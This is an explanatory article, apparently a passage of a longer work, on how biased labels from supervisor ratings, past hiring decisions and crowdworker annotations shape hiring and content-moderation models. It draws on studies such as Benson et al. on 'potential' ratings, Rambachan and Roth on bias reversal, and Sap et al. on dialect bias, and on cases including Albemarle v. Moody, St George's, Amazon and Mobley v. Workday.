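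Two further findings suggest that supervisors' errors do vary with race. Kraiger and Ford reported in 1985 that both Black and white supervisors gave higher ratings to workers of their own race, though only 14 of their samples had Black supervisors, and the samples came from both laboratory experiments and real workplaces. Their 1990 paper, *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined correlations from 25 studies and found that ratings tracked measured performance more closely for Black workers than for white ones. Supervisors may, for instance, have given some white workers the benefit of the doubt while judging Black workers by their results. The same pattern could arise if measured performance varied more among Black workers, so the correlations alone can't show whether supervisors judged the two groups differently.

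### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can isolate prejudice in an experiment by showing every rater the same CV or recorded performance and changing only the worker's name or sex. Any difference in the scores must then come from the raters. But the raters have never met the worker, and their scores have no consequences. The experiment can therefore show that a stereotype affects judgement, but not how much of the effect remains after a supervisor and an employee have worked together for a year.

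In a real workplace, researchers can have several supervisors rate the same people. If Black and white supervisors score the same workers differently, the workers' performance can't explain the difference. This design doesn't show which supervisors are right, and it can't detect any prejudice they share.

Comparing ratings with output for the same workers can expose a prejudice that supervisors share, if the output measure is fair. Sales per hour is a better check than total sales, and sales per hour against a target for that store and shift is better still. Even then, a woman whose manager always sends her to the quietest corner of the shop will have both low sales and a low rating, so the comparison will not expose any prejudice behind them.

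When a rating is a forecast, researchers can compare it with how the employee later performs. If supervisors give men and women the same score and the women then do better, the supervisors underestimated the women. Bias in promotion decisions is harder to test for. Suppose a company promotes everyone who scores above 60 on some fair scale, and the women above 60 happen to include several people at 95. The promoted women will outperform the promoted men on average, even though everyone faced the same standard. Researchers therefore try to compare the men and women who barely qualified for promotion.

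Statistical controls don't replace these designs. Men and women in the same job at the same pay level may look alike in the records, but comparing them misses part of the effect of prejudice if it kept some women out of that job. Benson and colleagues left such controls out of their main analysis for that reason.

### "Potential" at a large retailer

Benson and colleagues combined several of these checks at a North American retailer with more than 4,000 locations in the United States. They had the Nine Box ratings, pay and promotions of 29,809 salaried management-track employees, 41% of them women, from 2011 to 2015. Women made up 56% of entry-level store workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers.

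Each year the company promoted 12.6% of the men and 11.0% of the women in the data, so women were 13% less likely to be promoted. Performance ratings didn't explain the gap. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top score for performance and 21% less likely to get the bottom one. But the same supervisors rated women lower on potential, where they were 12% more likely than men to get the lowest score and 28% less likely to get the highest. The appendix shows that 16% of the women's ratings, but only 12% of the men's, combined the highest performance with the lowest potential, a group managers call "workhorses".

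Potential ratings also counted for more in promotions than performance ratings. Moving from a 2 to a 3 on potential was associated with a 9.0 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of promotion, compared with 3.2 points for the same step on performance. When Benson and colleagues compared men and women with the same potential rating, the gap in promotions shrank by 53%. Among people who also had the same performance rating, similar demographic details and the same work location, potential accounted for a third of the remaining gap.

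To check whether supervisors were right about the women's potential, the researchers looked at the next year's performance ratings. Women scored about 0.03 points higher than men who had started with the same ratings for both performance and potential. The difference is small on a three-point scale, but it is about a third of the difference between people with medium and low potential ratings, and it was in the opposite direction from the forecast. Still, a year later, supervisors again rated the women's potential about 0.05 points lower than that of men who had started with the same ratings.

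Those later scores were also supervisors' opinions, and supervisors might have inflated women's performance ratings to make up for rating their potential lower. But the company never showed employees their ratings, so inflated ones could not have consoled anyone. The best check comes from 1,062 sales workers whose output the company also measured against hourly targets, which it set centrally for each location, month and shift. Women did roughly 10% better against their targets than men did (0.094 on a logarithmic scale). They also received higher performance ratings than the men, but lower potential ratings. In this group, supervisors' performance ratings agreed with the sales records about which sex had done better, but their potential ratings did not.

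The evidence about employees on the edge of promotion is weaker. Benson and colleagues used changes in the number of vacancies to identify employees who were promoted only because a job was open. In the appendix, they estimate that promotion raised these women's next performance rating by 0.034 points and lowered the men's by 0.018. These estimates fit their conclusion that the company set a higher bar for women, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

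*Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), which accompanies the final version of the study, names two mechanisms behind the gap, stereotyping and strategic retention. Men were more likely to quit, especially after being passed over, and managers seem to have known it. They rated each employee's "risk of loss", and 35% of those rated high-risk left within a year, compared with 21% of those rated low-risk. Managers also gave high-risk employees better potential ratings, so these ratings partly reflected a wish to keep people from leaving. Strategic retention accounted for only 12% to 14% of the gender gap in potential ratings. The rest wasn't due to women having harsher managers, because a gap of 0.07 points remained between men and women rated by the same manager.

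Women might also have turned down promotions that clashed with caring for children. The company didn't record offers, but the researchers found large gaps among older workers and in promotions that didn't require moving. They had data from only one retailer and couldn't follow people long enough to see who would eventually make a good chief executive.

If a developer trained one model on the Nine Box grid's performance ratings and another on its potential ratings, the two models would score women differently, even though the same supervisors gave both sets of ratings on the same day. The potential ratings understated how well women went on to perform, but they would seem like the better target for a hiring model because employers want to predict how applicants will perform.

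### Vague ratings in American law

US courts dealt with this problem long before machine learning, because employers used supervisors' opinions to defend written tests. In the Supreme Court case *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), Black workers at a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, challenged ability tests that the company required for skilled jobs. Under Title VII, the company had to show that the tests were related to the work. Shortly before the trial, it hired an expert who compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, only four of the 105 employees in the study were Black.

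The U.S. Supreme Court found the study by Albemarle's expert "materially defective". The correlations were inconsistent across jobs and would not have justified requiring both tests for all the skilled work. The expert had also concentrated on jobs near the top of each career ladder. Nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used to rank people, or whether they had all used the same ones, and the Court wanted to know what the rankings measured before it would accept the result. A developer who tests a hiring model on held-back performance reviews is running much the same check as Albemarle's expert.

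Three years later, the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines use the term "criterion measure" for the outcome used to validate a test, which in machine learning would be the label. The EEOC's text tells employers to consider possible bias both in choosing the measure and in applying it, and says that "supervisory rating techniques and instructions to raters should be carefully developed". An employer who followed that advice would have to consider both the construct gap and the raters' prejudices.

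The Guidelines may not be in effect much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued a legal opinion that their approach to disparate impact and validation conflicts with Title VII. The federal personnel office then removed them from its own regulations, effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The firm expected the removal to have little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive parts. According to the National Law Review, the agency had not yet issued a final rule, but its agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

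The Justice Department also wants courts to treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws object that the department's reasoning departs from decades of Supreme Court decisions. No agency can overturn *Albemarle*, but if courts accepted the department's view, fewer employers would have to validate a hiring model, and fewer would have a legal reason to examine the ratings behind it.

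### Better ratings

The best-tested remedy for inconsistent ratings is frame-of-reference training. Trainers explain each aspect of performance, show examples of good, average and poor work, and have supervisors practise on recorded performances. They then compare the supervisors' scores with scores that experts have agreed on. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review of rater training found that this method improved accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations, and a larger 2012 review by Roch, Woehr and colleagues put the gain at about 0.5. Most of the trials took place in laboratories, where everyone watched the same recording. Accuracy in those trials meant agreement with the experts, so training would pass on any prejudice in their scores.

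Other researchers have directly tested whether changing the procedure reduces bias. Bauer and Baltes (2002) asked some participants to list specific good and bad things they had seen a person do before rating that person. Participants with traditional views of women rated women lower and less accurately than other participants did, but not if they had done this exercise first. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had each participant assess one applicant for police chief, described as either a man or a woman. Participants tended to treat whatever qualifications the applicant had as more important when the applicant was a man. The preference for men disappeared when participants had to commit to criteria before learning about the applicant. Participants in both studies were judging strangers, but an employer could copy either procedure at almost no cost.

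The length of a rating scale can also affect the gap between men's and women's ratings. *Scaling Down Inequality* (Rivera and Tilcsik, 2019) examines a North American university that changed its student evaluations of teaching from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated subjects, men had received clearly higher ratings than women on the old scale, and the gap all but vanished on the new one. An experiment with identical lecture transcripts produced the same pattern. Rivera and Tilcsik suggest that a perfect 10, unlike a 6, evokes brilliance, which people more readily see in men. The new scale may therefore have removed a way for students to express their stereotypes without changing the stereotypes themselves. Its ratings would still make better labels, as long as the shorter scale doesn't also hide real differences between teachers.

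A worse rating form can produce a smaller racial gap. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap was 0.15 when performance was measured with a single question and 0.33 when it was measured with several. One likely reason is that answers to a single question contain more noise, which hides differences of every kind, including any that come from prejudice. An employer who replaced a careful questionnaire with a single question might therefore halve the gap but end up with worse labels.

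Changing who does the rating was not a clear solution to the gender gap in potential ratings at the retailer. The gap was smaller under female managers, but they gave lower potential ratings to both men and women. Highly rated managers gave higher potential ratings overall, but with a larger gap.

Benson and colleagues also simulated changes in how the company used the ratings. Ignoring the potential ratings would nearly have closed the gender gap in promotions, but the people promoted would have performed worse on average, because those ratings, though biased, helped predict performance. Raising the potential ratings of the women with the highest performance scores closed the gap and improved the predicted performance of those promoted. The researchers doubted that a company could keep this up, since managers who knew about the increase might lower women's ratings to offset it.

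## Past hiring and admission decisions as labels

Supervisors can rate only the people a company has hired. The company has files on far more past applicants, and each file already shows whether the company hired the person. A developer can use those decisions as labels without a rating form or a definition of a good employee. Universities have the same kind of record for admissions.

A model trained this way estimates how likely the selectors were to choose someone with a given file. The estimate reflects merit only to the extent that their choices did. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) quotes a recruiter from the sociologist Lauren Rivera's study of elite firms: "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love". If enough recruiters favored squash players, a model would give squash a positive weight, and that weight would correctly predict selection because playing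 squash did improve people's chances. The paper also cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, so a label may reflect only about half a minute of thought.

The label "hired" depends on the applicant's decision as well as the selectors'. Someone who turned down an offer for a better one gets the same label as someone who failed the interview. A developer can avoid this by using the label "received an offer", but that label still describes what the selectors did.

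### A program that copied its selection panel

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places, and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to take over the first round of selection. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the program was meant to reduce the work, and the school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies in selection. Franglen studied how staff chose applicants, wrote rules to match, and adjusted them until, by 1979, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

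The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

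The evidence that the program worked was its close match with the panel, but that match couldn't have revealed the discrimination, because the panel discriminated too. Even a comparison with a perfectly fair panel might not have looked alarming. If each of the 60 lost an interview to someone else, the program's decisions would have differed from the fair panel's for 120 of 2,000 applicants and matched for the other 94%.

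The editorial argued that the program had added no new bias to the system. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the editorial raised concerns about admissions at other schools. Those concerns couldn't be checked, because the share of minority students at a school means little without the share among its applicants, which no one recorded.

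Franglen's program was a forerunner of machine learning, not an example of it. A person worked out its rules from the staff's choices, whereas a learning algorithm would have fitted weights to the records. Both methods are designed to reproduce the panel's decisions. But because the rules were handwritten, anyone at St George's could in principle have read them and found the penalty for a foreign surname. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

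### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case that did involve machine learning is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned, though much about it remains uncertain. In October 2018, Reuters cited unnamed people who knew the project as saying that Amazon had trained its models on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club or team, and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the software to ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't treat applicants unfairly in some other way.

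Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Some retellings omit that or overstate other details. The complaint in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over screening software, first describes most of the applicants in Amazon's data as white men, then describes all of them that way in the next paragraph. The second description can't be right, because the models could hardly have learned to penalise women's colleges from résumés that never mentioned them.

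Reuters didn't report which label Amazon attached to each résumé, and the explanation for the penalty depends on it. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the person, the most likely cause is that recruiters had turned down women more often than men with similar résumés. A supervised model gives a word a negative weight when the résumés containing it have worse labels than otherwise similar ones. A word's rarity alone doesn't make its weight negative, although when very few résumés contain the word, their worse labels could be due to chance. But if Amazon scored applicants by how closely they resembled its existing staff, the shortage of women on that staff would have mattered much more. The case is good evidence that a model can penalise women without having anyone's sex as an input, though it is hard to tell from it which fault in the data was responsible.

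### Outcomes that exist only for people who got in

An employer that distrusts its recruiters' choices can try to predict a later outcome instead, such as how well each new employee performed. But rejected applicants have no performance records, a problem known as selective labels. Likewise, banks have repayment records only for people they lent to, and colleges have grades only for students they admitted.

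The missing labels hinder testing as well as training. Suppose a new model recommends 100 past applicants, of whom the recruiters had hired 30. The developer can check how those 30 performed, but has no performance records for the other 70, about whom the model and the recruiters disagreed. The 30 may also not be typical of the 100, since the recruiters presumably had some reason for choosing them.

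Treating everyone the company rejected as a failure fills in the missing labels, but it also puts the recruiters' decisions back into the labels.

### How prejudice can make a group look better

Rambachan and Roth (*Bias In, Bias Out?*, 2019) proved that under some conditions a model trained on a prejudiced employer's records will have the opposite prejudice.

In a hypothetical example, a manager interviews men and women with identical CVs and predicts how well each would perform in the job. Her predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups and are right on average. She hires men with a predicted score of at least 60, but women only if theirs is at least 80. The men she hires will therefore average 80 and the women 90. A model with sex among its inputs would rate men with this CV higher if it were trained on her hiring decisions, but would rate women higher if it were trained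 on the performance of the people she hired.

| Label | Records used for training | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | People she hired | 80 | 90 |
| Was hired | All applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Performance, with 0 for everyone rejected | All applicants | 32 | 18 |

If the manager became more prejudiced and hired women only at 90 or above, the prediction for women in the first row would rise to 95. It would fall to 10% and 9.5 in the other two rows.

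The general argument takes only a little more algebra. Let μ be the average performance of applicants with a given file, and let V be how much better than μ the manager expects a particular person to do after meeting them. She hires someone when μ + V ≥ c + τ, where c is her ordinary bar and τ is the extra she demands from one group. A model trained on the performance of the people she hired from that group learns

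E[Y | hired] = μ + E[V | V ≥ c + τ − μ]

Raising τ removes the people with the lowest V, so the average among those who remain can't fall. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The theorem compares a prejudiced manager with a less prejudiced one. It doesn't guarantee that the group will be ranked above others, since its μ may be lower for other reasons, or that the predictions will be accurate. The true average for all applicants in the example is 50, so the model overrates men by 30 points and women by 40. The same logic works against a group for which a manager has set a lower threshold. If the manager in the example had hired women at 40 or above, those hired would have averaged 70, and the model would have ranked women below men with the same CV.

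Reversal happens only if the manager knows something that isn't in the data. If she chose from the CV alone, V would be zero for everyone, and a higher bar for women would change which CVs appeared in the training data but not what the model learned about any given CV. The performance measure also has to be fair. If supervisors took 15 points off every woman's rating, the women in the example would average 75, and the model would rank them below the men. Rambachan and Roth assume that the measure is fair, but an employer who uses supervisors' ratings can't assume that.

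The proof also assumes a manager who demands more from one group but still ranks its members sensibly. A manager who instead judges women less accurately than men may hire the wrong women, whose average could then be lower. If the model doesn't have sex or race as an input, the result is unchanged when the other features reveal it completely, but when they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups' predictions can move in either direction.

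Rambachan and Roth illustrated the argument with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 police searches. They treated some searches as if they had never happened, and varied how much less suspicion the simulated police needed to search a Black person than a white one. As this prejudice grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population. Models trained to predict whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people there. Because the researchers built in the prejudice, the exercise confirms that the effect appears in realistic data but can't establish that real police officers or hiring managers discriminate in the way the theorem requires.

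For employers, the main practical concern is the choice of label. Several papers that Rambachan and Roth cite describe the human decision as a common label for hiring models. Models trained on that label belong in the second row of the table, where more prejudice among the managers produces lower scores for women.

### When a model improves on its teachers

A model can sometimes do better than the people whose decisions supplied its data. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that whether the model removes their biases depends on how inconsistent their decisions were. If a company's screeners reject every graduate of little-known colleges, the records contain no evidence about how those graduates would have done. But if hurried screeners let 50 of them through more or less at random, as in a small experiment, and 20 of the 50 later win job offers, a developer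 can see that the usual policy was a mistake. This inconsistency helps only if the records include those later outcomes, because a model trained on the screening decisions alone would learn that such graduates rarely get through.

When prejudice is consistent, the data contains no exceptions for a model to learn from, and Cowgill's theory predicts that the model will codify the bias or make it worse. The inconsistencies that St George's hoped to remove may therefore have been the most useful part of its data.

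Cowgill tested the theory in a field experiment at a company that was hiring for white-collar jobs. A model trained on the company's past records scored new applicants. Of those it rated highly enough, a random group went straight to an interview, while human screeners decided on the rest as usual. The candidates the model picked were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Much of the gain came from people without the usual credentials, such as graduates of less selective colleges and applicants without an employee referral.

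The applicants who skipped the human screeners were chosen at random, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the result. But this was one employer with inconsistent screeners. At another company, the same software could have the same bias without bringing the same improvement.

An employer can choose to interview people it knows little about, rather than wait for its screeners to make lucky mistakes. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied this strategy using data from a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. To improve the choice of applicants for first-round interviews, they compared two models. Both predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both kept learning from new results.

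The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, a method called an upper confidence bound. For example, two applicants might each have an estimated 20% chance of being hired. The company has seen hundreds of people like the first, so the plausible range is 17% to 23%. It has seen few like the second, whose range is 5% to 35%. The standard model scores them equally, but the exploring model ranks them by the top of the range and picks the second. If people like her then do badly, her group's estimate falls and the model stops choosing them. If they do well, the company has found good applicants it would otherwise have missed.

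| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees later hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also selected more women than the human screeners did. The exploring model's hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it selected almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. A version that couldn't use race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the screeners did.

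The hiring rates for the two models are estimates from simulations on past applications. Many of the applicants the models selected had never been interviewed, so the researchers inferred their results from those of similar applicants who had. That is reasonable only if the screeners didn't act on information missing from the data. Li, Raymond and Bergman argue that the screeners couldn't have, because they never met the applicants and worked from largely the same résumés as the models.

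The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others, which allowed a further check. If screeners could spot hidden talent, the stricter ones should have picked better candidates, but they didn't. Among applicants who were interviewed, the screeners' preferences had almost no relation to who was eventually hired, while both models' scores predicted it well.

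The standard model's low share of Black and Hispanic applicants is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, even though the model learned from results among people whom human screeners had let through. A higher bar for one group produces the reversal only when screeners have private information, and screeners who work only from résumés have little. The model identified the screeners' mistakes about who would be hired, but it still favoured the kinds of applicants for whom the data already provided strong evidence.

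The hiring decision is also made by people, though later and after they have met the candidate. If the interviewers were prejudiced, both models would have learned to favor the candidates they preferred. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for a small group of the people hired, and their models' scores correlated more positively with these than did the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. They describe this evidence as suggestive. It makes the interview result look like a better label than the screeners' choice, but doesn't show that it is unbiased.

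### What *Mobley v. Workday* alleges

Outsiders rarely learn which labels a commercial screening product uses. The question is now before an American court in a case against Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

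Mobley (2024), in *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, alleges that Workday's tools base their recommendations on which candidates an employer has shown interest in, and so will recommend fewer people from a protected group if the employer disfavours them. If so, the labels come from the employer's own behaviour. Mobley made the allegation "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. Workday says the claims in the suit are false.

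In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but let Mobley argue that the tools have a disparate impact and that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) cites the alleged bias in the training data as one reason his claim was plausible. At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so the order isn't a finding about how the software works. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the legal bar for that step as low. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

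More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. One of the three compares a résumé with the job posting, which a program can do without learning from anyone's past choices, so Mobley's account of how the tools learn may fit only some of the features. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

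## Labels from paid annotators and language models

An employer that distrusts its old ratings and hiring decisions can pay outside annotators to judge whether, for example, past applications, recorded interviews or samples of work are good. Developers usually buy such labels through a crowdworking website. They write instructions, have several annotators label each item, and keep the majority's answer. Unlike a manager who wants to keep a good worker, the annotators have no stake in the result, but they know only what they are shown.

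The best evidence about bought labels comes from data on offensive language, which social-media companies need to train their moderation software.

### What a majority vote removes

Consider a good written answer from a job applicant, which each annotator has a 20% chance of misjudging through carelessness. If five annotators work independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them slip on the same answer, which happens about 6% of the time. Now suppose the applicant writes in a dialect that many people consider uneducated, and 60% of the available annotators would mark the answer down for it. Five annotators picked at random will then produce the wrong label 68% of the time. For an odd number n of annotators who each have a chance p of being wrong, the chance of a wrong majority is

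Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n.

| Annotators per answer | Wrong majority if p = 20% | Wrong majority if p = 40% | Wrong majority if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

Adding annotators brings the label closer to what most of the pool would say. That removes the effects of carelessness and, eventually, of a prejudice that only a minority holds, but it strengthens the effect of a prejudice that most of them share. Even a minority prejudice can affect the labels more as the first few annotators are added. If annotators misjudge 20% of one group's good answers and 40% of another's, replacing one annotator with a majority vote of five widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 26.

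In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case, using the difference between two groups' shares of positive labels, which demographic parity requires to be zero. For a small crowd of annotators who all lean the same way, the researchers' upper limit on this gap grows with the square root of the number of annotators. They describe voting under these conditions as "a bias accumulator rather than a filter", although an upper limit shows only how large the gap could get.

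As the crowd grows, the gap converges exponentially fast to the gap in the true labels, provided enough annotators are reliable. If the reliable ones are right at least 75% of the time and the rest might always be wrong, more than two-thirds of the crowd must be reliable for right answers to outnumber wrong ones on average. They must also be reliable about every group, so someone who judges standard English accurately but usually misjudges a dialect doesn't count.

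### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for such a prejudice in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One had 25,000 tweets, each labelled by at least three crowdworkers, and the other had 100,000, each labelled by five. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

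They then trained a model on the smaller collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the model flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94%) than on the other tweets (88%). The model could wrongly flag 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and still be 94% accurate only if annotators had called at least 87% of the test tweets in that dialect offensive, so a model could score well by flagging nearly all of them. Perspective, a commercial detector trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect regard both as harmless.

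The correlations alone don't prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection came from searching for terms in a database of hate speech, which could have picked up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied the instructions for the same 1,351 tweets. They collected five new labels for each tweet under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

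| What annotators had to go on | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. A few extra words in the instructions changed roughly one label in ten. The experiment can't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

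Other researchers soon found the same pattern. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained models on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five models flagged African American English substantially more often, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation. The problem has lasted. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that toxic-bert, a publicly available detector, was tested on 10,000 samples of each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English.

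### Whose answers differ

If white annotators misread the dialect, hiring more Black annotators might solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether annotators' race or beliefs affected their ratings more. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questionnaires about their beliefs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post.

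Annotators who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs found posts hostile to Black people less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). For posts in African American English, the relation was much weaker than many later summaries suggest. In the larger group of annotators, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating such posts as racist, and no significant correlation with rating them as offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. In the study with more posts, conservatives rated the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

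These results make it doubtful that recruiting annotators by race would fix the labels, and later studies add to that doubt. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) cites repeated findings that demographic traits don't predict how an individual annotator will answer. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that giving a language model annotators' gender, age, race and education barely improved its predictions of their labels, while training it on each person's earlier labels helped considerably. In *Who and What?* (2026), among annotator traits, only opinions about the particular post, such as whether a website should remove it, predicted toxicity labels in all three parts of the data.

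An annotator's membership of a group can still matter when the post is about that group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected 40,000 toxicity labels for posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Latinos, with half the labels coming from members of the group the post was about. This ensures that members have a say, but a developer must still decide what to do when they disagree with other annotators or with one another.

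### What the question asks for

Detailed instructions can remove most disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given full guidelines.

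Greater agreement doesn't make labels fairer, because guidelines can contain a prejudice too. But people can inspect a written rule. An employer could read a grading guide and find that it takes points off for a regional accent, whereas twenty private opinions about what sounds professional would be much harder to challenge.

Developers also have to ask annotators the right kind of question. Many who want to automate a rule have annotators record facts, then let software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed that this produces different labels from asking people whether someone broke the rule. They invented a dress code, a school-meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a code for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments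 and had 20 people label every item in each of two conditions. In one condition, annotators saw only the list of features and said which were present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the other, annotators read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Of the meals that people disagreed on most, 63% had significantly different labels under the two methods.

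Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The difference remained when they told the fact-labellers what setting the item came from, when they asked about compliance instead of violation, and when they asked for the verdict before the reasons. Prejudice is an unlikely cause, since nobody was judging people in the meal and dog settings. The researchers suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation.

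Models trained on the factual labels learned the harsher standard. When tested against people's direct judgements, they flagged more violations where people saw none. Their accuracy fell by as much as it does when 20% to 40% of the training labels are randomly corrupted. In a preliminary check on the online comments, the extra violations were slightly more common in comments that mentioned women (14.6 percentage points) than men (13.5).

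An employer could make the same mistake by paying annotators to note whether call-centre workers "interrupted a customer", then treating every "yes" as misconduct. A supervisor listening to the same calls would excuse some interruptions. But a supervisor may excuse some workers more readily than others, so direct judgements aren't necessarily better labels. Balagopalan's team recommend collecting new judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, and acknowledge that this costs much more than reusing old labels.

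### One correct label or several

Researchers disagree about whether a subjective label has one correct value. Some think annotators' answers are imperfect readings of a true label, and look for better ways to combine them. Others think people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive or an interview went well, so a dataset should keep every answer. They call this approach perspectivism.

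In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for finding a better consensus among annotators. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, so annotators who seem more accurate count for more. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that such methods treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. If most annotators share a prejudice, the method can rate the fair minority as unreliable and give their labels less weight.

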